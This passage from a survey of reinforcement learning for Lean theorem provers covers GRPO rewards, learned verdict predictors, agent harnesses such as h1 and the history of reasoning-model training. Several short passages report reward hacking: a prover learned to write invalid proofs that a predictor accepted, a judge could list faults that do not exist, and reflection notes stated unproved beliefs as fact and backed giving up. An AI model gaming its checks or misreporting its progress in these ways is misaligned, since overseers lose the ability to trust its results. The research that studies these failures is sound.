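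Such groups are common for both very easy and very hard theorems. If a model proves a theorem once in 1,000 attempts on average, a group of 32 attempts will all fail 97% of the time. If it succeeds once in ten attempts, they will all fail 3% of the time. He and colleagues avoided wasting updates on uniform groups by collecting proofs from mixed groups until they had a full batch, but the model still used computation to generate the discarded attempts.

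The signal disappears because GRPO compares the attempts with each other. An algorithm that gave each failed proof a reward of −1 would still make those proofs less likely, but it wouldn't show the model a correct one.

### Rewarding individual tactics

Lean reports where the errors in a proof are, so a program can grade a failed proof tactic by tactic. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) gave every tactic in a successful proof a score of 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error scored −0.05, and the faulty tactic and everything after it scored −0.1, since the later tactics build on a broken proof. They subtracted the group's pass rate from each score and added the result to GRPO's usual advantage, but only at the tactic's first token, which normally determines which tactic it is.

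Suppose two of eight proofs pass. The pass rate is 0.25, and each failed proof has an ordinary advantage of −0.58. If one of them goes wrong at its third tactic, the advantages at the first tokens are:

- tactics 1 and 2: −0.58 + (−0.05 − 0.25) = −0.88
- tactic 3 onwards: −0.58 + (−0.1 − 0.25) = −0.93

Training therefore discourages the valid steps almost as much as the mistake. The tactic scores matter more when all eight proofs fail, because the ordinary advantage is then zero and the scores of −0.05 and −0.1 are the only signal. When all eight pass, the ordinary advantage and the tactic scores are both zero.

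Kim and Yun trained two provers with 7 billion parameters, one of them Dong and Ma's STP. They tested them on miniF2F and on ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics, with 64 attempts per problem:

| Reward | STP, miniF2F | STP, ProofNet | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, miniF2F | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 56.7% | 19.1% | 57.2% | 17.7% |
| Whole proof only | 57.9% | 19.0% | 57.4% | 17.6% |
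| Tactics only | 56.8% | 17.9% | 57.8% | 17.6% |
| Both | 59.2% | 19.0% | 57.8% | 18.5% |

The largest gain, 2.5 points, is about six problems out of 244, and repeated evaluations of the same model varied by up to one point. The other differences are too small to mean much. Tactic scores alone helped little, probably because a valid step can be useless, like choosing 7 as the middle term in the Metamath example.

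Rajaee and colleagues tried to reward progress as well as validity. An invalid tactic scored 0, and a valid one scored

r = 2 · ln(1 + e^((goals before − goals after)/2))

A tactic that closes a goal scores 1.95, one that leaves the number of goals unchanged scores 1.39, and one that turns a goal into two scores 0.95. `induction k` therefore scores fairly low, even when it is the right way to start the proof. The formula covers only one step, so a tactic gets no credit for making the remaining goals easier.

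After this training, 51.0% of the model's top eight tactics at each step were valid, up from 40.8%. It found proofs in up to 20% less time, but the share of theorems it proved rose only from 52.76% to 53.21%. Another version learned only to prefer valid tactics to invalid ones. Its share of valid tactics also rose, to 44.8%, but it proved 50.85% of the theorems, fewer than the original model. The team suspects it learned to write longer tactics, which tended to be valid in the training pairs without being useful.

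### Training on error messages

When a proof fails, Lean returns an error message and the goal that was open at that point, which is far more information than a pass or fail. Models get little training on such messages because public collections contain almost only correct proofs.

Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, made 260,125 incorrect proofs by altering 39,492 correct ones. In about 60% of cases they replaced a theorem with a similar one. In the others they swapped a tactic for a related one, or had a language model rewrite either one line or the whole end of the proof. They then trained models to take a broken proof and Lean's message, explain the mistake and write the corrected proof.

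The models had one attempt at each of 1,835 new broken proofs:

| Model | All errors | Swapped theorem | Swapped tactic | Rewritten line | Rewritten ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 1.1% | 0.5% | 1.8% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| The same, after repair training | 27.4% | 26.8% | 39.7% | 16.0% | 13.2% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 8 billion | 15.5% | 12.7% | 19.6% | 20.0% | 19.4% |
| The same, after repair training | 34.6% | 36.8% | 41.7% | 18.5% | 20.8% |
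| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32 billion | 26.8% | 23.0% | 34.2% | 28.5% | 32.6% |

The small general-purpose model narrowly beat a specialized prover eight times its size, but that result depends on the mix of errors. Goedel-Prover's 8-billion-parameter version improved a lot on swapped theorems and tactics but hardly changed on errors written by a language model. Those errors are presumably closer to a prover's own mistakes, and the untrained 32-billion-parameter version did much better on them. The test also measures only single repairs, so it doesn't show how many more theorems a prover would prove with this training.

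A prover doesn't always need error messages while it searches, either. Vamshi and Yang gave their tree search only the number of attempts that compiled, plus scores from a language model acting as critic. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 87.1% of miniF2F-test. A rival method that feeds Lean's error messages back to the same prover solved 86.2% with 260 attempts. The two searches also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the messages, but it suggests that a count of passes can guide a search quite well.

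### Predicting Lean's verdict

If a prover learns little from each verdict, it needs many of them, and checking that many proofs takes time. Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026) measured the checking time in *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* while training a prover with 8 billion parameters. Lean took about 420 seconds to check each batch of 1,024 proofs on 64 parallel workers. That was 40% of the time for a training step, and the GPUs were mostly idle during the check.

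They therefore trained two language models to predict Lean's output. The first reads a proof and outputs only "true" or "false". If it outputs "true", the second copies out the proof and inserts the goals and error messages it predicts Lean would produce. The pair accepts a proof only if both models do. On 68,932 proof attempts by other provers, the pair's verdicts matched Lean's 87.8% of the time, and the pair ran about four times as fast as Lean.

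In training, Lean and the predictor start on each batch together. The predictor finishes after about 90 seconds. By then Lean has judged about 43% of the proofs, and the program uses predictions for the rest. The team compared this hybrid with Lean alone, under two different time limits, on all 488 miniF2F problems:

| Source of reward | 1 attempt | 32 attempts | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
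| Before reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 72.8% | – |
| Lean, 60 seconds per proof | 62.4% | 71.3% | 1,050 s |
| Lean and predictor | 62.2% | 72.4% | 720 s |
| Lean, 13 seconds per proof | 59.8% | 69.7% | 720 s |

The hybrid saved almost a third of the time with no visible drop in the finished prover's scores. Lean checked all the proofs in this final test, so the scores don't depend on the predictor.

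During training, the share of invalid proofs that the predictor accepted rose from 17.8% at step 25 to 28.9% by step 250, as the prover learned to write invalid proofs that looked right. In a run with a much smaller predictor, the share reached 99.6%, even though Lean still supplied many of the rewards. The larger predictor's error rate had mostly levelled off by the end, but the runs lasted only one pass through the training data, and longer training might have pushed it higher.

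Some of Lean's own rewards were also wrong, because a proof that runs out of time counts as a failure. The team rechecked 870 such proofs with a 10-minute limit. Lean finished checking 797 of them, and 463 were valid. The predictor accepted about 80% of those valid proofs, so it restored some of the rewards lost to timeouts. In Kim and Yun's experiments, however, a 15-second limit gave the best overall results and sometimes beat a 30-second limit, perhaps because it favoured short proofs.

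A predictor would be less useful with faster hardware. The team expects smaller gains for groups with as much checking capacity as Kimina-Prover, which used 640 processor cores.

### New abilities or better odds?

Suppose training raises a model's chance of proving a theorem from one in 10,000 to one in ten. This will look like a new ability to someone who makes 32 attempts, but only like a gain in efficiency to someone who makes 100,000, because the original model would almost certainly have found a proof in that many. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so it could in principle produce any proof, and the dispute over whether training adds new abilities only makes sense for a stated number of attempts.

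Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started the current debate with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better when both had one attempt at each problem, but the original models did better when both had tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the original model could also solve nearly every problem that a trained model solved. They concluded that the training had made models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but had made some of those solutions harder to find.

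They used ordinary mathematics problems, where the program checks only the final answer, so a model given enough attempts can reach it by luck. To check for this, they read the original models' reasoning on the hardest problems those models had solved. At least one solution had sound reasoning for 24 of 25 problems on an easy benchmark and for five of six on AIME. Lucky guesses probably don't explain the result, but these samples are small. They also found that the original model would have been likely to write the trained model's solutions, but this evidence comes from only two problems.

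In two experiments with Lean, where formal proofs rule out lucky answers, training improved a prover's results when it had few attempts at each theorem but worsened them when it had many. The prover trained by He and colleagues did better with up to 16 attempts and worse with several hundred. The one trained by Milikic and colleagues, with Lean alone and a 60-second limit, gained 8.6 points with one attempt and lost 1.5 with 32.

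Besides rewarding rare proofs more, He and colleagues tried to prevent the decline by making several updates on each batch. GRPO's clipping stops the common proofs from affecting the update once their probability has risen enough, so the later updates go to the rare ones. The table counts how many of 9,600 training theorems each version proved in a single pass, with 32 attempts at each:

| Version | Theorems proved |
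|---|---|
| No training | 7,707 |
| Standard GRPO | 7,860 |
| Two updates per batch | 8,008 |
| Two updates and extra reward for rare proofs | 8,065 |

Each theorem was new to the model when it came up, so memorized proofs can't explain the gains. But an earlier prover had already proved almost all of these theorems in a search that used a huge amount of compute. The experiment shows that training can beat 32 attempts by the original model, but not whether the original model would have found the same proofs with thousands of attempts.

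*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a drop in a model's many-attempt score can hide real gains. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its success rate is probably around 1/8, so its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, which is practically 1. Most updates go to problems like this, where more training can't improve the 256-attempt score but can make the model's answers less varied and leave it unable to solve some other problems.

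They found that after training, a model could solve some problems it had previously failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. Some of the gains could be chance, because a model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts still has a 28% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Their other experiment is more convincing. They trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, giving each failure a reward of −1, and the 256-attempt score on difficult benchmarks rose above the original model's. The model had no correct answers to imitate in those updates, so the improvement must have come from giving up wrong ones. *CoRPO* (2025) describes a consistent earlier result, in which penalizing failures alone helped at every number of attempts, while rewarding successes alone reduced variety.

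Chen and colleagues' method, built on this idea, mostly preserved what the original model could do. With 256 attempts, the trained model matched the original or beat it by less than half a point on three benchmarks. On AIME 2025, it scored 63.3% to the original's 53.3%, a difference of three problems out of 30. All these experiments used models of about 7 billion parameters and one training set.

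Cai and colleagues got a larger improvement by also training on a teacher's worked solutions. In each of three rounds, they found the problems at the edge of a model's ability, trained it on solutions to about 20 of them, and then ran GRPO. The average score with 256 attempts rose by 9.8 points over the original models, while plain GRPO lowered it by 0.5. Some of the new ability may have come from the teacher's solutions, since Yue and colleagues had found that training on a stronger model's reasoning extends what a model can solve.

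A model's earlier training also seems to matter. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the score at 32 attempts per question when it started directly from a partly pretrained model. When the model had first been trained on correct solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning mostly sharpened existing abilities. The original model might still catch up if given more than 32 attempts, as it did in many of Yue and colleagues' tests.

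Evidence from inside the models also supports the sceptical view. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changed which answers the models gave but not how they internally represented arithmetic errors. This is a narrow test, because a model could learn a new way to prove theorems without changing how it represents arithmetic errors.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that plain reinforcement learning mainly reweights solutions the model already samples, whereas search or a teacher can supply others. Many of the provers in this history had a source of new solutions, so results about plain reinforcement learning don't carry over to them directly. GPT-f and Evariste searched for proofs. OpenAI's 2022 system also practised on generated inequalities of increasing depth, and only the retrained version proved any of the hardest ones. The best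 evidence that plain GRPO can help a prover even with a huge number of attempts is still that DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 solved more problems than its starting version at 102,400 attempts per problem, though only about seven more.

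## Do general reasoning models still need training on a proof checker?

In 2024, the best-known results in formal mathematics came from AlphaProof, which had learned from whether Lean accepted its proofs. By late 2026, general-purpose language models that used Lean as a tool were proving more benchmark theorems than the specialized provers. A strong general model therefore no longer seems to need separate training as a prover. It's less clear whether it needs any training on a checker, because the companies that build these models disclose little about their training.

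### Gold medals in ordinary prose

In July 2025, a year after AlphaProof's silver-medal result, several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* calls that summer the tipping point, when mathematicians who had dismissed AI as too error-prone began to try it.

OpenAI reports that its general-purpose reasoning model scored 35 of 42 points, a gold-medal result. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think also reached gold-medal level using only natural language. Models that work in prose can be given the problems in the same wording as students, but someone has to grade their proofs.

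Provers that wrote Lean did about as well. Harmonic's Aristotle also performed at gold-medal level, and ByteDance's Seed-Prover solved five problems in its most compute-intensive mode. But formal proofs took far more computation to produce. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), by Jiangjie Chen, Wenxiang Chen and colleagues at ByteDance, notes that AlphaProof solved only 56% of PutnamBench, using about 500 TPU-days per problem. DeepSeekMath-V2, which writes proofs in prose, had a near-perfect score on the 2024 Putnam competition, whose problems are harder than the benchmark's average. The ByteDance team therefore asked whether formal proving was still worth pursuing.

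### A learned judge instead of a checker

In November 2025, Zhihong Shao, Yuxiang Luo and colleagues at DeepSeek presented DeepSeekMath-V2, which learned from a language model trained to judge proofs. Comparing final answers with a key was not enough, because a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and many proof problems have no final answer.

The judge reads a proof, lists its faults and scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor flaws, or 0 if it fails. Human experts scored the first proofs used to train the judge. A judge rewarded only for matching the experts' scores could earn the reward while listing faults that don't exist, so the team also trained a model to check whether the listed faults were real.

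The judge's scores then became the reward for a model that writes proofs. This model also assesses its own proofs and gets a higher reward when its assessment is accurate, which encourages it to fix faults before submitting. As the model improves, its remaining mistakes become harder to find, so the team ran the judge many times on difficult new proofs and trained the judge further on the combined results.

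This method works on any problem that people can state in ordinary language, even if Mathlib lacks the definitions it needs. But a writer can learn to produce flawed proofs that the judge accepts, as Milikic and colleagues' prover did with the model that predicted Lean's verdicts. The Putnam result shows that a learned judge can be good enough for competition problems, where proofs are a page or two long and experts can grade examples. Research proofs are longer, and even specialists sometimes misjudge them.

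### Training a model to use Lean

ByteDance's team argued that Lean was still worth using because a model can practise with it at scale and always get a correct verdict. Earlier provers called Lean either after every tactic or once per proof. Seed-Prover 1.5 submits one lemma at a time and can choose when to do so. Lemmas that pass stay in its context, so it doesn't have to write them again. It can also search Mathlib and run Python programs, with up to 28 tool calls per attempt.

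The team first trained the model on examples of tool use, then with reinforcement learning, using a reward of 1 for a proof that Lean accepted and −1 for anything else. They left out theorems that the starting model proved easily or could not prove at all. Over more than 1,000 training steps, the success rate on the training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%, while the average attempt fell from about 15 tool calls to 10 and from about 28,000 tokens to 17,000. The success rate also rose on 200 PutnamBench problems used for evaluation, which is good evidence that training on rewards from Lean improved this model.

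By itself, the trained model solved 359 of 660 PutnamBench problems. The full system, which searches for longer and plans in prose, solved 580. One language model writes an informal proof, a second turns it into a Lean sketch made of unproved lemmas, and the prover tries to prove or disprove each lemma. If a lemma is too hard, the system repeats the process on it.

Lean can confirm that the lemmas in a sketch imply the theorem, but it can't check whether they are easier to prove. The ByteDance team therefore added a language model as a judge when training its sketch-writing model. To earn the reward, a sketch had to compile, contain at least three lemmas and score at least 0.7 from the judge.

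Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition within nine hours. Axiom Math's AxiomProver solved eight during the competition, according to Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean, and later solved all 12. Numina-Lean-Agent also solved all 12, without a specially trained prover. It runs Anthropic's general model Claude Opus 4.5 in the coding program Claude Code, and can call other general models for informal proofs and advice. For the hardest problem, its developers gave it a $1,000 budget and a special workflow in which one agent split the proof into parts for other agents.

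### How h1 works

The Numina result raised the question of how much of this machinery a general model needs. Moalla and colleagues at Meta tested this in October 2026 with h1, a harness that doesn't tell the model how to divide up a proof or what to try next. The model works in a loop:

1. **Edit.** The model changes part of a Lean file that contains the theorem. It can also search Mathlib, look up definitions and test fragments of code.
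2. **Compile.** After every edit, h1 compiles the file and returns Lean's error messages and the goals still open.
3. **Submit.** When the model thinks it has finished, or has used up its turns, h1 checks the file with SafeVerify.
4. **Reflect.** If SafeVerify rejects the proof, another call to a language model condenses the session into notes on what the model proved, which library theorems were useful and what failed.
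5. **Repeat.** The model continues from the current file and the notes until a proof passes or the money runs out.

For example, to prove that n + 0 = n, the model might start an induction and leave a placeholder in each case. Compiling the file would show it the two goals, 0 + 0 = 0 and (n + 1) + 0 = n + 1, which it could then prove separately. HyperTree Proof Search needed a search program and a critic to decide which goal to work on, but h1 leaves that choice to the language model.

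The instructions for writing the notes had to be careful because, in early runs, the notes sometimes presented the model's unproved beliefs as facts or supported its decision to give up, and the model accepted this in the next round. The instructions now require wording such as "You concluded the theorem was false" and forbid calling a problem impossible. The main prompt also mentions George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics after mistaking them for homework. On six open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, one attempt with the detailed instructions did better than six attempts with one-line instructions. Each attempt had a limit of $150.

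Other details of the harness also made a large difference. With Google's small model Gemini 3 Flash, h1 solved 69 of 100 Putnam problems for at most $20 per problem. AxProverBase, another simple loop, solved 18 with the same model and limit. It rewrites the whole proof after each round of feedback, whereas h1 makes small edits. Reflecting after every turn reduced h1's score to 50, while reflecting every 10 turns raised it to 72. Reflecting every 200 turns lowered it to 60, probably because the model handles very long contexts less well. A weak harness can therefore make a general model look much worse at formal proving than it is.

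### General models overtake the trained provers

The table compares h1 with systems that contain a model trained for formal proving. These systems include Leanstral 1.5, an open model from the French company Mistral that uses only 6 billion parameters at a time, and AlphaProof Nexus, which combines AlphaProof with Gemini 3.1 Pro. FATE-X has 100 algebra problems at the level of a PhD qualifying exam or harder. The right-hand column shows results on the 100 problems from *Formal Conjectures* with known solutions.

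| System | PutnamBench | FATE-X | Formal Conjectures, solved problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof | 56.1% | – | 48.7% |
| Leanstral 1.5 | – | 34% | 38% |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 87.9% | 33% | – |
| AlphaProof Nexus, development version | – | – | 66% |
| h1 with DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.0% | 43% | 64% |
| h1 with GPT-5.5 | 99.7% | – | – |
| h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 90% | 78% |

With GPT-5.5, h1 solved 670 of 672 PutnamBench problems in one run each, at an average cost of about $9 per problem. It solved the other two when given eight more attempts at each, on an updated version of the benchmark that corrected one of the two statements. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap open model, solved a slightly higher percentage than Seed-Prover 1.5 for about $1 per problem. With GPT-5.6 Sol, h1 also solved all six problems from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad for about $8 each. AxiomProver had also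 solved all six.

The eight open problems that h1 settled are stronger evidence of ability, because the model had no published solution to remember. One concerns W(k), the smallest N for which every two-colouring of the numbers from 1 to N contains k evenly spaced numbers of the same colour. The problem was to show that W(k)/2ᵏ grows without limit. The known values W(3) = 9, W(4) = 35 and W(5) = 178 give ratios of about 1.1, 2.2 and 5.6, but a few values can't establish the result for all k. Moalla and colleagues corrected two of the eight problem statements before h1 proved them.

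### What these comparisons can't separate

Moalla and colleagues compare h1's 78 solved problems with a score of 50 for AlphaProof, which *Formal Conjectures* now lists as an average of 48.7 over ten runs. The gap reflects about two years of progress in language models as well as the difference in method. AlphaProof also ran without Test-Time RL, its extra training on variants of each problem. The budgets are hard to compare because AlphaProof ran a tree search on Google's chips, while h1 had a limit in dollars.

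Despite the benchmark's name, only 50 of the 100 problems are research results, and 43 are tests of definitions or basic facts about them. About 98% of such statements have proofs in the public repository, so a recent general model could have seen many of those proofs in training. A newer version of the set contains only research results that have no known formal proof.

AlphaProof Nexus allows a fairer comparison, because Moalla and colleagues could run h1 with the same general model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Nexus has the model write proof sketches, rates them with other language model calls, develops the best ones further and sends some subgoals to AlphaProof. It has settled nine Erdős problems. Its developers also tested a basic version, a simple loop without AlphaProof.

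| Erdős problems compared | h1, one attempt | Basic Nexus, one attempt | Full Nexus, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 68.8% | 35.7% | 71.7% |
| The five that all three systems solved | 82.5% | – | 76% |

On the five problems, h1 cost about $121 per success and full Nexus about $317, not counting the cost of running AlphaProof. But h1 did worse on the sixth problem, where all 16 of its attempts ended when Lean timed out, while full Nexus succeeded in half of its attempts. Full Nexus also did twice as well as the basic version with one attempt, but it had sketches and parallel provers as well as AlphaProof, so the result doesn't show how much the trained prover contributed. With ten attempts, the basic version reached 81.8%.

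These comparisons measure the effects of different harnesses. To find out whether training on Lean still helps, researchers would have to train one of two copies of a strong general model on Lean's proof-checking results, then run both in the same harness. The closest comparison is ByteDance's, of its model before and after reinforcement learning. Training helped a lot, but that model had been a specialized prover from the start.

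The evidence that general models benefit from access to Lean is much clearer. *Formal Conjectures* reports that GPT-5.6 Luna, another OpenAI model, solved 26.5% of the 100 problems when it had to write each proof in one go, and 62% when it could use Lean over many turns. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from 38.6% to 68%. Part of that gain comes from having more chances to get the proof right, but a model can use those chances only if it can find out which proofs fail.

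### Have general models already trained on Lean?

A model that writes valid Lean must have learned the language somewhere, and Mathlib and many proofs by people and earlier provers are public. In Stérin (2026), a thread on the Lean chat server, users discussed whether Claude Opus 4.6 could have recalled an existing proof about a four-state Turing machine when it produced a new one. Stérin replied that solutions to the other problems in the experiment had never been online. The model is therefore unlikely to have memorized those solutions, but it could still have learned to write Lean from other people's code.

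Training on the text of formal proofs is also different from being rewarded for writing them. A company that already trains its models with automatic rewards in mathematics and programming would have good reason to include Lean problems, since the checker's verdicts are exact and take little compute. Moalla and colleagues acknowledge that most of the leading models are black boxes and that they can't rule out that the training data included benchmark problems.

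Calling a model "general-purpose" doesn't establish that it wasn't trained on a proof checker. In his talk *Lean*, de Moura (2026) described how a general-purpose AI with "no special training for theorem proving" translated the compression library zlib into Lean and proved the code correct. De Moura created Lean but not the AI model, so his description is weak evidence about how the model was trained. A company could also call a model general-purpose if formal proofs were a small part of its reinforcement learning. In that case, training on a checker would still contribute to the results.

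### The checker as certifier

Proof checkers became more important for their original purpose, verifying proofs, as models began to produce research mathematics faster than people could referee it. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The Xena post reports that about 45% came with proof code that a computer could check. Readers have to judge the rest as they would any other paper.

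Lean had also been important in September, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the Millennium Prize problem of whether the equations of fluid flow in three dimensions always have smooth solutions. OpenAI's proof shows that a smooth flow under an external force can break down in finite time. About 10,000 agents worked on the proof for 88 hours, according to Moalla and colleagues. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a blog post from the following day, notes that OpenAI had fully formalized its results in Lean and that a competing project by the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge also used Lean.

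OpenAI proved a formal statement that was already in *Formal Conjectures*, changing only technical details such as imports. This helps guard against proving the wrong theorem, because the people who wrote the statement had no stake in this proof. Statements already in the collection were also used to confirm a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about polynomial maps.

Agents can now formalize old proofs that would have taken people many years. Anthropic's Fermat project used Prove2Me, a platform that organizes a large proof as a tree of statements, each linked to those it depends on. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group behind the platform, reports that the agents proved 29,500 intermediate theorems in 11 days. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), the agents used a general-purpose research model and about six billion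 output tokens, or roughly 200,000 for each intermediate theorem.

According to Anthropic's technical report, people occasionally commented on priorities or encouraged the agents, but the only Lean written by people was the one-line statement of the theorem. The agents wrote the intermediate statements and checked one another's. A badly chosen intermediate statement could waste days of work, but only the final statement had to be right, and comparator confirmed that it matched the version in Mathlib.

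In October 2026, Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that dozens of agents, directed by its staff, had formalized the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long, and the agents found errors in it, most of them minor. The final statement is much harder to check than that of Fermat's Last Theorem, because it has to describe 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones.

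A Lean proof doesn't replace an explanation that mathematicians can follow. When Claude improved a long-studied bound concerning the Riemann zeta function from 41.6% to 67.2%, it also produced a formally verifiable proof. Anthropic still had two of its mathematicians study the argument and write a short version for experts, and asked two outside specialists to examine the paper. More generally, Jiang and colleagues point out that a checked proof doesn't show that a result is new or important.

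## Did the training of reasoning models come from theorem proving?

The training of reasoning models came only partly from theorem proving. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length, usually in ordinary language, before it answers. Well-known early examples are OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025. DeepSeek trained R1 much as it had trained a prover a few months earlier, using reinforcement learning in which a program checked the model's output to determine the reward.

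That resemblance alone doesn't show that the training of reasoning models came from theorem proving, because two groups can have the same idea independently or take it from a common source. A link is documented if a paper or its credits acknowledge it. It is plausible if the methods, dates and people fit but nobody has acknowledged it, and unsupported if there is no good evidence either way. The documented links mostly involve expert iteration, which researchers working on provers and on reasoning models both took from work on board games. Researchers used GRPO, the algorithm behind R1, for ordinary mathematics before applying it to theorem proving.

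### OpenAI's learned verifiers

About a year after GPT-f, another OpenAI team applied a similar idea to school mathematics in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). The team built GSM8K, a dataset of 8,500 word problems with solutions in ordinary language. They had a language model write 100 solutions to each training problem and labeled a solution correct if its final answer was right. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the label. For each test problem, the verifier ranked 100 new solutions, and the system gave the top one as its answer. With a verifier, a model with 6 billion parameters did slightly better than one with 175 billion that had only learned from the human solutions.

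Cobbe and colleagues' verifier works much like GPT-f's value function, which learned from earlier searches to predict whether a goal was provable. They describe their main version, which updates its estimate after every token, as a value function. Both teams found that when they trained the solution-writing model for too long, it became overconfident and its attempts became less varied.

The labels came from a different source. A proof checker checks every step, while an answer key can be used to check only the final answer. If a problem asks for 16/64 in lowest terms, a model that crosses out the two sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, and its faulty method counts as a success. A learned verifier can also make mistakes. When Cobbe and colleagues used theirs to choose among more than 400 solutions, accuracy began to fall, and they suspected that the larger pool contained more wrong solutions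 that happened to score well. With a sound proof checker, extra attempts can't reduce the number of theorems proved.

GPT-f also learned to write better proofs by training on the ones it found. In the GSM8K experiments, the verdicts were used to train only the verifier, while the model that wrote the solutions learned from solutions written by people.

The GSM8K paper cites no work on theorem proving, so there is no documented influence from GPT-f. But John Schulman, who co-wrote the paper, had read drafts of the GPT-f paper. Polu and Sutskever credit Harri Edwards and Yura Burda with inspiring some of their ideas, and Cobbe and colleagues thank the same two for "many insightful conversations". Some influence is plausible, but using a model to rank candidate answers is a fairly obvious idea, and the GSM8K paper cites other groups that had done so for stories and word problems.

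### STaR and expert iteration

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, trained the model that does the reasoning. They started with about ten worked examples and a large set of questions with known answers, then repeated four steps:

1. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer to each question.
2. Where the answer is wrong, the model tries again with the correct answer as a hint.
3. A program keeps the reasoning that led to a correct answer and deletes the hints.
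4. The researchers train the original model on this reasoning, and the new model begins the next round.

One of their sample questions asks where you put your grapes just before checking out. The model is told that the answer is "grocery cart" and only has to explain why. This hint lets it learn from questions it would otherwise keep getting wrong. A prover can't benefit in the same way, because the statement of a theorem already includes what it has to prove.

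After this training, a model with 6 billion parameters answered 72.5% of questions on a common-sense test correctly, while a model 30 times larger, trained to answer directly, scored 73.0%. The smaller model also reached 89.5% accuracy in adding numbers of up to five digits after 16 rounds. A version trained on 10,000 sums without reasoning reached 76.3%.

The loop is a form of expert iteration, with an answer key instead of a proof checker. It is also close to reinforcement learning, as Zelikman and colleagues show. If R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a standard reinforcement learning update changes the model in the direction

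sum over all questions x of the average of R · ∇ log p(r, y | x)

where p(r, y | x) is the probability that the model writes the reasoning r and the answer y. The gradient ∇ gives the change to the model that would raise this probability fastest. Every attempt with a wrong answer is multiplied by 0 and drops out, just as it does when a program deletes it from the training data.

Zelikman and colleagues name expert iteration as an inspiration and cite the 2017 paper on the board game Hex that introduced the term. They also discuss OpenAI's second prover, published a month earlier, which also used expert iteration. By their account, that prover needed problems translated into Lean, a direct check on each proof, many attempts at each problem, a separate value function and a model already trained on mathematics. They point out that many fields don't meet all these conditions. Their own method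 needs only the answers, but this means nothing checks the reasoning.

The STaR paper also presents its method as, to its authors' knowledge, the first by which a pretrained large language model repeatedly improves itself. GPT-f arguably did this 18 months earlier. It was a smaller model, but OpenAI had pretrained it on web text and then trained it for two rounds on proofs it had found itself.

Yuhuai Wu, one of STaR's two lead authors, was already working on theorem proving. Wu had helped create INT, a program that generates inequalities to prove. Polu and Sutskever modelled part of GPT-f's artificial training data on INT. Two months after STaR, Wu was the first author of the paper that used Codex to translate competition problems into Isabelle.

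The record therefore shows that STaR drew on expert iteration and that Wu and his coauthors knew how provers had used it. Wu's experience with provers plausibly shaped the method, but the paper doesn't say so. Polu and Sutskever had also compared GPT-f's training to expert iteration and cited a source for it. The written evidence suggests that GPT-f and STaR share a source in expert iteration, rather than that STaR came from GPT-f.

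### GRPO's route through DeepSeek

The history is easiest to trace through three DeepSeek papers that use GRPO, an algorithm that scores each attempt against others at the same problem. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, February 2024) introduced GRPO to train a model on mathematics problems in ordinary language. Shao, Wang and colleagues adapted it from PPO, which Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI had published in 2017 and which many developers used for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

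The rewards in this first version came from a learned model. Shao and colleagues argue that comparing attempts with each other suits such reward models, because developers usually train them on comparisons between answers to the same question. The reward model's training labels were based on whether solutions reached the right answer, so an exact check indirectly influenced the rewards.

*DeepSeekMath* mentions GPT-f in its main text only as an example of a model trained on mathematics papers. Shao and colleagues tested an earlier version of their model on formal proofs, and it proved 24.6% of the miniF2F-test problems in Isabelle with Sledgehammer's help. But their GRPO training used only school and competition problems written in ordinary language.

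Six months later, Xin and colleagues used GRPO to train DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5. They credit Shao and colleagues' paper for the algorithm and built the prover on the same base model, so both came from work on informal mathematics. They replaced the learned reward with the result of Lean's proof check and called the method "reinforcement learning from proof assistant feedback". They write that the feedback in such training typically comes from a trained reward model, and they describe Lean's rigorous checks as an advantage of formal mathematics.

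Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, then applied GRPO to a much larger general model. Their first version, R1-Zero, skipped the usual stage of training on human-written solutions. The settings show how the method changed along the way:

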